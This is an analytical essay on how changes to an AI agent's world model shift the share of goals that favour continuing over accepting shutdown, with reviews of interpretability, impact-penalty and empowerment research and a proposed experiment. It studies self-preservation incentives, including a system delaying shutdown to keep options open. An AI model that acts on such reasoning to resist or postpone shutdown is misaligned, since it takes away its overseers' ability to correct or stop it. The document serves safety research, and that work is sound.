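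## How a change of world model changes which actions keep options open

The counts so far assume that the agent's world model stays fixed, but training and later learning can add or remove distinctions. For example, a system that represented being switched off as a single outcome might come to represent several ways of being off. That would change the list of outcomes and might change the share of goals that favour staying on.

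### Refinement, coarsening and replacement

Let φ_old(s) and φ_new(s) be the system's representations of a detailed situation s before and after the change. The new ontology refines the old one if it splits some old outcomes and merges none. There is then a function g that takes each new outcome to the old outcome it came from:

φ_old(s) = g(φ_new(s))

Coarsening is the reverse. Some old outcomes merge and none split, so the old representation determines the new one. In a replacement, some old outcomes merge and others split, so neither representation determines the other. For example, a model that sorts fruit by colour refines its representation if it starts to record size as well. If it switches to sorting by species instead, it replaces the representation, because red and green apples merge while red apples and cherries split.

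A carried-over goal gives each new outcome the value of the old outcome it corresponds to. After a refinement this is easy to define:

U_new(z) = U_old(g(z))

Coarsening or replacing the world model can make one new outcome correspond to several old ones with different values, so the definition also needs a rule for combining those values.

A refinement leaves probabilities open as well as values. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out that someone who adds distinctions to a probabilistic model also has to judge their relative weights. A model that learns that "off" can mean five things needs a probability for each, and its earlier version doesn't supply them.

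### Splitting "off" into five futures

Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to the single outcome "off", or continue and finish one of three projects. Each goal assigns the four outcomes values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so 3/4 of goals favour continuing.

The system's model then learns to divide "off" into five futures. The developers might delete the system, archive it, retrain it, restart it later or replace it with a newer one. The shutdown mechanism and the projects have not changed.

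If the system carries over its old goal, each of the five futures has the value that "off" had. The system can now tell deletion from archiving but doesn't prefer one to the other. Accepting shutdown is worth the same as before, so the share stays at 3/4, whether or not the system can influence which future follows.

Now suppose the five futures get fresh values, each independent and uniform between 0 and 1, perhaps because further training has made the system care about the differences. If it can't influence which future follows, and all five are equally likely, shutdown is worth their mean, M. The system prefers shutdown only if all three projects are worth less than M, which has probability M³ for a given M. The share of goals that favour continuing is therefore 1 − E[M³]. The mean of five uniform values has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/60, and its distribution is symmetric, so

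E[M³] = (1/2)³ + 3 × (1/2) × (1/60) = 0.15

and the share rises to 0.85. The rise comes from the bias against chance that Gallow describes.

If the system can choose which future follows, for instance because the developers honour a request in its last message, it has five possible outcomes to choose from after shutdown and three if it continues. Each of the eight is equally likely to be the best, so the share of cases in which continuing is best falls to 3/8.

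| State of the world model and the goals | Share favouring continuing |
|---|---|
| "Off" is one outcome | 3/4 |
| "Off" splits into five, goal carried over | 3/4 |
| "Off" splits into five with fresh values, no control | 0.85 |
| "Off" splits into five with fresh values, full control | 3/8 |

The fall to 3/8 is the same reversal that adding variants of death produced in Pac-Man, except that here the agent changed rather than the game. In this example, a new distinction changes the count only if the goals depend on it, and whether the count rises or falls depends on whether the agent can use the distinction to choose its actions.

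Both conditions can hold partially. Goals might use only some of the new distinctions. If training could make the system care whether it is deleted but not which of the other four futures follows, the five futures fall into two groups. With full control, 3/5 of goals then favour continuing. In general the share is 3/(3 + k), where k is the number of groups in the trainable partition. Most goals still favour continuing when k is 2, and most favour shutdown only when k is 4 or 5.

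The system may also have only partial control, with the developers honouring its request with probability q and otherwise picking one of the five futures at random. The share is 0.675 at q = 1/2 and returns to its original level of 3/4 when q is about 0.32. The split therefore makes shutdown more attractive than before if q is above that value, and continuing more attractive if q is below it.

The 3/4 and the 3/8 hold for independent values from any continuous distribution, because only the ranking matters, but the 0.85 depends on the distribution. Suppose each goal gives a value of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to everything else. Before the split, 3/4 of these goals favour continuing. After it there are eight such goals, and five of them value one of the futures in which the system is off. A system with any of those five prefers shutdown even without control over which future follows, because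 a 1-in-5 chance of the valued outcome is better than none. The share that favours continuing is therefore 3/8 with or without control. The result is different for goals that every outcome but one satisfies. Without control, continuing is better if the bad outcome is one of the five futures, and the two choices tie if it is one of the projects. As in Tarsney's four-outcome example, the answer depends on which kind of goal training tends to produce.

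### Merging outcomes

A coarser model can remove the advantage of continuing, as merging the two fruits did in Pac-Man. If the system represents all three projects as "on", and each goal assigns new values to "on" and "off", half of goals favour "on" and half favour "off". The result is the same if the value of "on" is the average of the three old values, because that average is as likely to be above the value of "off" as below it.

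The action that best serves a particular goal can change after the merger, even though the merged outcome's value is the average of the old values. A system that valued the projects at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and "off" at 0.5 would have stayed on to finish the first project. After the merger, "on" has a value of 0.4, so the system accepts shutdown. It may still be physically able to finish the first project, but it can no longer plan to do that project rather than the others.

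Merging outcomes doesn't always undo the effect of splitting them, either. If the system with five fresh values for the ways of being off merges those outcomes again and gives "off" their average value, its ontology returns to one outcome for shutdown and three for continuing. But because the value of "off" is now an average of five values, 0.85 of goals favour continuing, compared with 0.75 at the start. Two systems with identical ontologies can thus have different shares of goals that favour continuing, because their goals have different histories, and inspecting only the finished world models would not reveal the difference.

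### Carrying a goal into a different ontology

Replacing the system's world model can make some outcomes of staying on count as the same as outcomes of shutting down. Suppose the model stops tracking whether the system is running and tracks only which of projects A, B and C gets finished. If the system shuts down, its human colleagues finish A or B with equal probability. The new model merges "the system finished A" with "colleagues finished A", which the old model kept separate. It also splits the old model's single "off" outcome according to which project gets finished.

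If the system continues, it can choose among A, B and C, while shutdown gives a lottery over A and B. If the three values all differ, the best of them is worth more than the average of A and B, so continuing is better for every goal. If the system could also tell its colleagues whether to finish A or B, continuing would be strictly better for the one third of goals that rank C highest, and continuing and shutdown would tie for the rest. In both versions, everything available after shutdown is also available to a system that continues. Tarsney relies on this inclusion, which was missing from the old ontology because no project counted as the same outcome as "off".

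But these are new values for A, B and C. A system that tries to carry over its old goal has a problem, because "A is finished" corresponds partly to "the system finished A" and partly to "off". De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its new model is based on quantum physics and contains no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

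Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the agent's theory changes. This advantage of the interface view did not come up in the earlier debate over Pac-Man. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may tamper with any signal used to represent those changes.

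De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old set of states and O₁ the new one. The translation uses a stochastic map φ from O₁ to O₀, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. (This φ is different from the state abstractions above, since it relates two models.) The new utility of a state z is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

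U_new(z) = Σ φ(x | z) × U_old(x)

where the sum runs over the old states x.

The map φ should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a second map in the other direction and asks how well each model can simulate the other. For example, we can translate a new state into the old model, predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that brings these predictions, and predictions of what the agent will observe, as close as possible to those of the model being simulated. The difference is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

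De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five cells. A search from random starting points found several locally best solutions. The best of ten runs matched the cells like this:

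| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, each with probability of about 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would expect. De Blanc also notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for most cells, but the middle cell of the new corridor maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

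The corridor also shows that translating goals from the old model, rather than drawing new ones, changes how often each cell is best. If the five cells get independent values, each is best for 1/5 of goals. If the values come from the old model, the middle cell is worth about the average of old cells 2 and 3, so it is never the best, and each of the other four is best for 1/4 of goals. Under any map of this kind, the value of a new state is a weighted average of old values, so a translated goal can't rank a newly discovered state above everything the agent already knew about.

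In the shutdown example, de Blanc's method would presumably map most of the five futures to "off", since in all of them the system receives no input and its actions have no effect. In "restarted later", however, the system would act and observe again. Suppose the method maps that future to finishing the first project instead, and the system can choose among the five futures. Shutdown then offers the old values of "off" and the first project, while continuing offers those of all three projects. Continuing is strictly better for 1/2 of goals, shutdown is strictly better for 1/4, and they tie for the other 1/4. So even when goals are carried over from the old model, the share that favors continuing can change if part of an old outcome turns out, under the new model, to be more like another one.

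De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method covers models with finitely many states and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It also relies on designers to write the utility function and build in the translation. A trained network whose representations change might not revise its goals in this way.

### Distinctions that survive a change of model

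Some concepts may be safer to build goals on because any good model of the same environment would contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind for latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. They consider two agents, which we can treat as one system before and after its model changes.

The two models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. In each model, the latent variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that once we know its value, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A second condition, redundancy, is that we can work out the latent variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A natural latent meets both conditions.

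Suppose X₁ is a machine's power light and X₂ is its network traffic. We can tell from either one whether the machine is running. If the brightness of the light is unrelated to the amount of traffic once we know whether the machine is running, then "running or not" is a natural latent for X₁ and X₂.

By the theorem, the old latent variable is a function of every new one the system could adopt under these constraints if and only if the old one is natural. If it is natural, it contains only information that X₁ and X₂ share. Any new latent variable that explains their connection must contain all of that information, so the old one is a function of it. Conversely, suppose the old variable is a function of every allowed new one. The new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and it could equally use X₂. The old variable must therefore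 be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which makes it natural.

This guarantee provides the function g from the definition of refinement, at least for this distinction. The new model may split "not running" into five futures, but it can't merge "running" with "not running" if it still explains the light and the traffic. A goal that depends only on whether the machine is running can therefore be carried over exactly to the new model. If the new latent variable is also natural, the old and new variables are functions of each other, so the two models make the same distinction.

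An option count would then stay the same if the system's possible goals depended only on distinctions natural in both models, and if the models agreed about which outcomes each action can bring about. The second condition is not part of the theorem, which is about predicting observations, not about what an agent can control.

The theorem doesn't limit how many further distinctions a model can draw. The difference between deletion and archiving may be visible in only one place, such as a developer's file. It isn't redundant across the light and the traffic, so another model isn't guaranteed to represent it, though it could. A system can also keep a concept while its goal changes. Its new model might still contain "off" after further training leads the system to care only about whether it is archived, and the share would then depend on the new goal.

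Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some fact that we can learn from either one alone. More often these conditions hold approximately, as with the temperature of a gas. Measuring any moderately large region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in distant regions are nearly unrelated.

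Wentworth and Lorell show that the guarantee degrades gradually in such cases. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails were in the majority, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, which is equivalent to being about 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. This error is small for prediction, but a goal could give enormous weight to the cases where the two concepts differ, and a capable agent might seek those cases out.

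### Growing awareness in decision theory

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar change in people, who often discover possibilities they had never considered. Most of this work concerns what a person should then believe. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into two.

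When awareness grows in this model, people rank lotteries over the old consequences as they did before, so the utilities of those consequences carry over. The relative probabilities of the old states also stay the same, so if one was twice as likely as another, it still is. Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism because probability moves proportionally from old possibilities to new ones, whereas in ordinary learning it moves from possibilities that the evidence rules out to those that remain. Their model doesn't determine how probable the new states are.

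This model adds new consequences to the list but never splits an old one. We can describe the shutdown example in two ways, and the model doesn't determine which is right. If the five futures are different states that all lead to the old consequence "off", the goal carries over and the share stays at 3/4. If they are new consequences, the old utilities don't determine their values, and any of the other results is possible.

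Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, makes this missing choice explicit. He defends a similar rule for beliefs but accepts that applying it first requires choosing an embedding, which specifies what each old possibility corresponds to in the new set. He draws this lesson from two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2020). In one, you hear singing in the shower of a shared flat and think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then you realise there may be another tenant. In the other, you expect a coin to show heads or a lion with equal probability, then learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead of a lion.

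In both examples, one of two possibilities has an alternative you hadn't considered. But it seems reasonable to become more confident that the singer is a tenant, and not that the coin will land tails. Bradley treats the other tenant as a new possibility added to the old ones, and Stonehenge as splitting the old possibility of tails.

The same choice arises for values. Suppose the system represented "off" as deletion before its model changed. It could treat the discovery as a split, so that all five futures keep the old value of "off". It could also treat deletion as the old outcome and the other four as additions, so that only deletion keeps the old value. If the additions get fresh values and the system can choose among the five, the share is 3/4 under the first embedding and 3/8 under the second. The old and new lists of outcomes are the same in both cases, so the lists alone aren't enough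 to predict the change. De Blanc's map is one way of choosing an embedding, based on how the states behave.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that any general rule preserves beliefs when awareness grows. In one of their examples, a refinement, you know that a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy in French or German, and then realise that the difficulty of the language matters too. You expect the owner to choose a film with simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy. Bradley would separate this into two steps, first becoming aware of the new possibility and then drawing an inference from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the separation artificial. The dispute matters little for an option count, which depends on the beliefs the system ends up with. But the example suggests that splitting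 "off" into several outcomes may also change other parts of the model. A system that learns why developers archive some systems and delete others may also revise its view of what will happen if it continues.

Discovering a new outcome can even rule out old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) allows for this by letting a new consequence reduce the probability of some old states to zero. If the system learned about the five futures and, at the same time, that one of its three projects was impossible, the share with fresh values and full control would be 2/7 instead of 3/8.

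An agent may also expect its awareness to grow. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She might prefer to go ahead under every contingency she can describe and still decide against it, because she thinks there may be others she can't describe and expects them to be bad. In their model, she represents these with a catch-all, an abstract possibility with its own probability and value.

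A system that expects its world model to improve could have the same reason to delay shutdown that the gold collector had to store both lumps. Suppose it suspects that "off" covers five futures it would value differently, but it can't yet tell them apart. If it accepts shutdown now, it gets one of the five at random, which is worth 1/2 on average. If it stays on until its model improves, it can choose any of the five futures or three projects, and the best of the eight is worth 8/9 on average. If waiting doesn't lower any of these values, waiting is better under every goal that values all eight differently, even though the system will then choose some form of shutdown under 5/8 of those goals.

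The system has this reason to delay only if it expects both to care about the new distinctions and to be able to influence which future follows. If it expects to keep its old goal, it already knows how much it values "off" and gains nothing by waiting. Developers could also remove the reason by describing the kinds of shutdown in advance and letting the system choose among them immediately.

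## Evidence on how representations change with training and scale

Real networks gain and lose distinctions as they train, and researchers can track some of these changes, usually by studying features rather than whole outcomes. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each of a model's internal states as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and infer what it represents from the texts that activate it.

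Separate feature dictionaries for two stages of training are hard to compare because feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder instead uses a single list of features for all stages and gives each feature a separate direction at each stage. The length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at that stage.

### When features appear and disappear

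Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots from throughout the training of two open language models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features already existed in the random network before training and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur.

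Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the 32 snapshots. That is close to the maximum, because 20 of the snapshots come from before step 10,000, and a feature that forms at step 1,000 can appear in at most 21. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk".

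A model refines its ontology when it adds new features while keeping its old ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a change in the other direction, in which detectors for particular tokens gave way to detectors for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had stopped improving, so a performance test wouldn't have revealed it. A group detector doesn't merge outcomes if other features still separate the members of the group, but those members are equivalent under a goal that depends only on that detector. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found that features in several subject areas emerged at thresholds in both training time and model size.

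Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven points in the training of two Pythia models and matched features active on the same text. The number of new features per step fell about fortyfold during the first 1% of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the features active in the most varied contexts at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those active in the least varied contexts.

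About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. By the end, 64% of the smaller model's active features belonged to a hierarchy below these lasting features, in which a narrower feature is active mostly where a broader one is. But 99.6% of the links between the lasting features didn't connect a category to one of its members. For example, a feature for text around hashtags was below a feature for sentence openings such as "However". A hierarchy of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a broad concept has split into narrower ones, or that one outcome has split into several.

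A feature can also persist while its encoding changes. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their later ones. When Stecher and colleagues removed the lasting features from the smaller model, its prediction error rose by 0.90 nats, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Keeping the features but giving them their directions from step 1,000 raised the error by 0.96 nats. The model still made the same distinctions, but the rest of the model couldn't use them in their old form.

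The same could happen to a goal that is a weighted sum of internal features. If the features rotate and the weights don't, the goal changes even though the model can still distinguish the same outcomes. Training normally adjusts both together, but nothing guarantees that it preserves the goal.

### Splits that come from the measuring tool

Some apparent splits come from the dictionary, not the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a small example of a network that represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog".

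| Size of dictionary | Features it contains | Can it tell a cat from a dog? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog" | No |
| 2 | "Pet cat" and "pet dog" | Yes |
| 3 | "Pet", "cat" and "dog" | Yes |

A researcher who moved from the smallest dictionary to the next would see one concept split into two. With a third feature, a general concept of a pet would seem to appear, even though the network had not changed. *Tree SAE* (2026) also warns that enlarging a dictionary makes splitting worse.

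Counting outcomes by the features in a dictionary therefore gives the modeller back some of the discretion that using the agent's own world model was supposed to remove. A crosscoder at least applies the same dictionary to every snapshot. Ge and colleagues found that features rarely split in their crosscoder, and that the splits occurred among very active features with similar meanings, but a fixed dictionary can still have too many or too few features.

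### What later training changes

Goals that a system acquires after pretraining can use only the distinctions its world model already has, unless the later training adds more. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of later training, using the same base models and mathematics data for both. The two kinds were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce complete worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it received feedback only on its final answer.

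A crosscoder scored each feature from 0 (only the base model has it) to 1 (only the tuned model has it), with 0.5 meaning that both have it equally. Most features scored near 0.5 after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features above 0.8 and pushed a noticeable number of old ones towards 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

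Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were consistently more active after reinforcement learning across five kinds of task. Switching off the 50 features in the first model made it fail 46% of such questions on one science test. Forcing the same features to be highly active in its base model made it answer 36% of such questions correctly, so the base model already had useful features that it wasn't activating.

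In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied one fixed dictionary of features to 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the change was in about ten features near the output. The features that strengthened mainly concerned arithmetic symbols, formatting and breaks between steps. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Given up to 64 attempts per problem, the base version of a related model solved all 29 problems that the model had apparently learned to solve through reinforcement learning.

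Reinforcement learning in these experiments seems to have changed mostly how the system uses φ in V(s) = U(φ(s)), while supervised fine-tuning also changed φ itself. If this holds more widely, researchers could check before reinforcement learning begins whether φ distinguishes, for example, deletion from archiving. That would restore some of the early warning that Shimi wanted from the theory.

This may not hold for systems that learn by acting over long periods. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the base models already knew much of what they needed to solve them. An agent in an unfamiliar environment might have to learn new distinctions before it could earn any reward. Even in mathematics, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41% when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps.

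How much representations appear to change also depends on the training method and the measuring tools. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports much weaker internal changes in models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, than in models trained by other reinforcement-learning methods. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, so they can miss new ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how they can also make a feature seem to exist only in the tuned model when the base model encodes the same concept with a different combination of features.

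### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could partly predict a future system's ontology from existing systems.

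One measure of similarity between two models' representations uses nearest neighbours. For each captioned image in a set, researchers find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly to it and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, two unrelated models would score about 1% on average (10/1,023). Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all the samples at once.

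Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider representations have more accidental similarity when the number of samples is fixed, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers that might match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times, repeated the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data typically produced.

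Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in how close those things are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two differences, since CKA is global and also depends on distances. They devised a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the samples in each model by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links the two networks share. After the correction, this score also generally rose with model capacity. When the team also required the distances to match,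 both local and global agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies small transformers trained on artificial languages that share higher-level grammar but differ in lower-level rules. The measurements roughly match those on real language models, which suggests that shared structure in the data can produce similar representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares four studies of convergence and finds that their different criteria lead to conflicting conclusions about the same models.

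Counting options requires knowing the distances between outcomes. Suppose two versions of the household robot discussed earlier represent four outcomes as points on a line.

| Outcome | Position in first robot | Position in second robot |
|---|---|---|
| On, first chore | 0 | 0 |
| On, second chore | 3 | 3 |
| Off until morning | 10 | 10 |
| Off for good | 12 | 10.01 |

Each outcome has the same nearest neighbour for both robots, and the spanning trees are the same, so both measures that ignore distance give a perfect score. Under the earlier limit of 5 units of value per unit of distance, the first robot's values for the two ways of being off can differ by up to 10, but the second robot's can differ by at most 0.05. For practical purposes the second robot has only one way of being off, so 2/3 of its orderings favour staying on, instead of 1/2.

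Average scores can also hide disagreement about a few important situations. If 4 of 1,024 samples concern shutdown, their own neighbours account for only 0.4% of the nearest-neighbour score. Two models with identical representations can also have different goals. Developers could copy a pretrained model, reward one copy for preferring archiving to deletion, and train the other only on mathematics. Both copies might represent the difference between archiving and deletion, but only the first would have a reason to act on it.

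### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

Some researchers have used learned representations to measure options directly. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a training method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. With N auxiliary goals, the agent's training reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and behaved optimally afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

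*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns on the grid, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

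The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress each screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q for that reward, and usually another 3.9 million training with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
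|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The results depended on the encoding. Turner and colleagues also tried using a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen as the auxiliary goal. This cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, but only slightly in the others. They then tested learned codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, using random weighted sums of these numbers as auxiliary goals. Longer codes usually led to more side effects.

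This result doesn't establish that a finer ontology makes an agent preserve fewer options. A longer code can draw more distinctions, but the auxiliary goals also became harder to learn as the code grew, and badly estimated Q values would weaken the penalty too. A short code also wasn't always best. When every episode used a new level, a code of 16 numbers showed promise for reducing side effects without losing reward.

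The encoding was also separate from the agent's own world model. It was used to generate the auxiliary goals from images of the screen, while the policy trained with the penalty used the game's internal state. Changing the encoding therefore changed what the designers penalised, but not necessarily what the agent could tell apart.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's options without using any goals. In the original definition, which *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) restates, it is the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to the state n steps later, or the most information that the agent's actions can carry about that state. For a single step,

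E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A. I is mutual information, S′ is the next state, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is high if many different states could come next, and the second is low if the action reliably determines which one does. If each action always leads to the same next state, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. An action with a random result adds little, because the agent doesn't control which state follows.

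*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. Empowerment also depends on which states count as distinct. In the shutdown example, accepting shutdown leaves 0 bits of empowerment if "off" is one outcome, but log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits if the system can choose among five futures. Continuing leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in both cases.

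If empowerment is computed over the states that a world model distinguishes (the representable partition), splitting "off" into several states makes shutdown the choice with more empowerment. This is true even if the system keeps its old goal and doesn't care which future follows, so a change in empowerment doesn't by itself predict a change in behaviour.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a version of empowerment that averages the information over the states an agent visits under its own policy. If rewards are uniformly distributed across states, it gives a lower bound on the agent's average reward. That assumption is much like the one behind Turner's measure of power.

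*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies empowerment to a person working with an AI assistant. The person accepts or rejects the assistant's suggestion and adds more text, and empowerment measures how much these choices affect later text. Measures over text have the same paraphrase problem as the interface view. If every wording counts as a different state, an agent that can phrase one answer in a thousand ways has about 10 bits of empowerment, even if it can't affect anything else. Computing empowerment over a world model's latent states would reduce this problem if those states didn't depend on wording.

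### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed an agent's ontology and then measured whether the agent kept more or fewer options open, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The feature studies tracked representations but not options, and the SafeLife study varied the encoding used in a penalty rather than the agent's ontology.

A small version of the experiment looks feasible. An agent could continue to one of three rooms, or shut down and use its last action to choose one of five final screens. It would predict the next latent state and the reward with separate parts, as PlaNet does. Researchers would train two groups of world models on the same observations. The first group would have to predict which final screen appears, while the second group's training objective would ignore the differences between the screens. A third group could predict an irrelevant detail,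 such as wall colour, to check that extra prediction alone doesn't change the result. Researchers would use probes and fine-tuning to confirm which models separated the five screens.

The researchers would then freeze the world models and train a new reward part for each of 100 goals. Each goal would give the eight endings independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the shutdown example, the first group should continue under about 38% of the goals, and the second, which can learn only an average value for the five screens, under about 85%. Both groups would have the same interface, environment and designers' rewards. A gap that large would be easy to detect with 100 goals in each group.

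To test whether goals carry over, the researchers could take trained agents from the second group and teach their world models to predict the final screens, without further reward training. If the goals carry over, the share should stay near 85%. The share could change if the reward part assigns accidental values to the newly separated states, or if the directions it relies on rotate. The researchers could also make the five screens identical again inside the first group's models and check whether those agents go back to continuing.

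A similar test on a language model could take pretraining snapshots from before and after the model learns to distinguish deletion from archiving, and give both the same reinforcement learning. The snapshots would also differ in many other ways, so any difference in their behaviour would be harder to attribute to that distinction.
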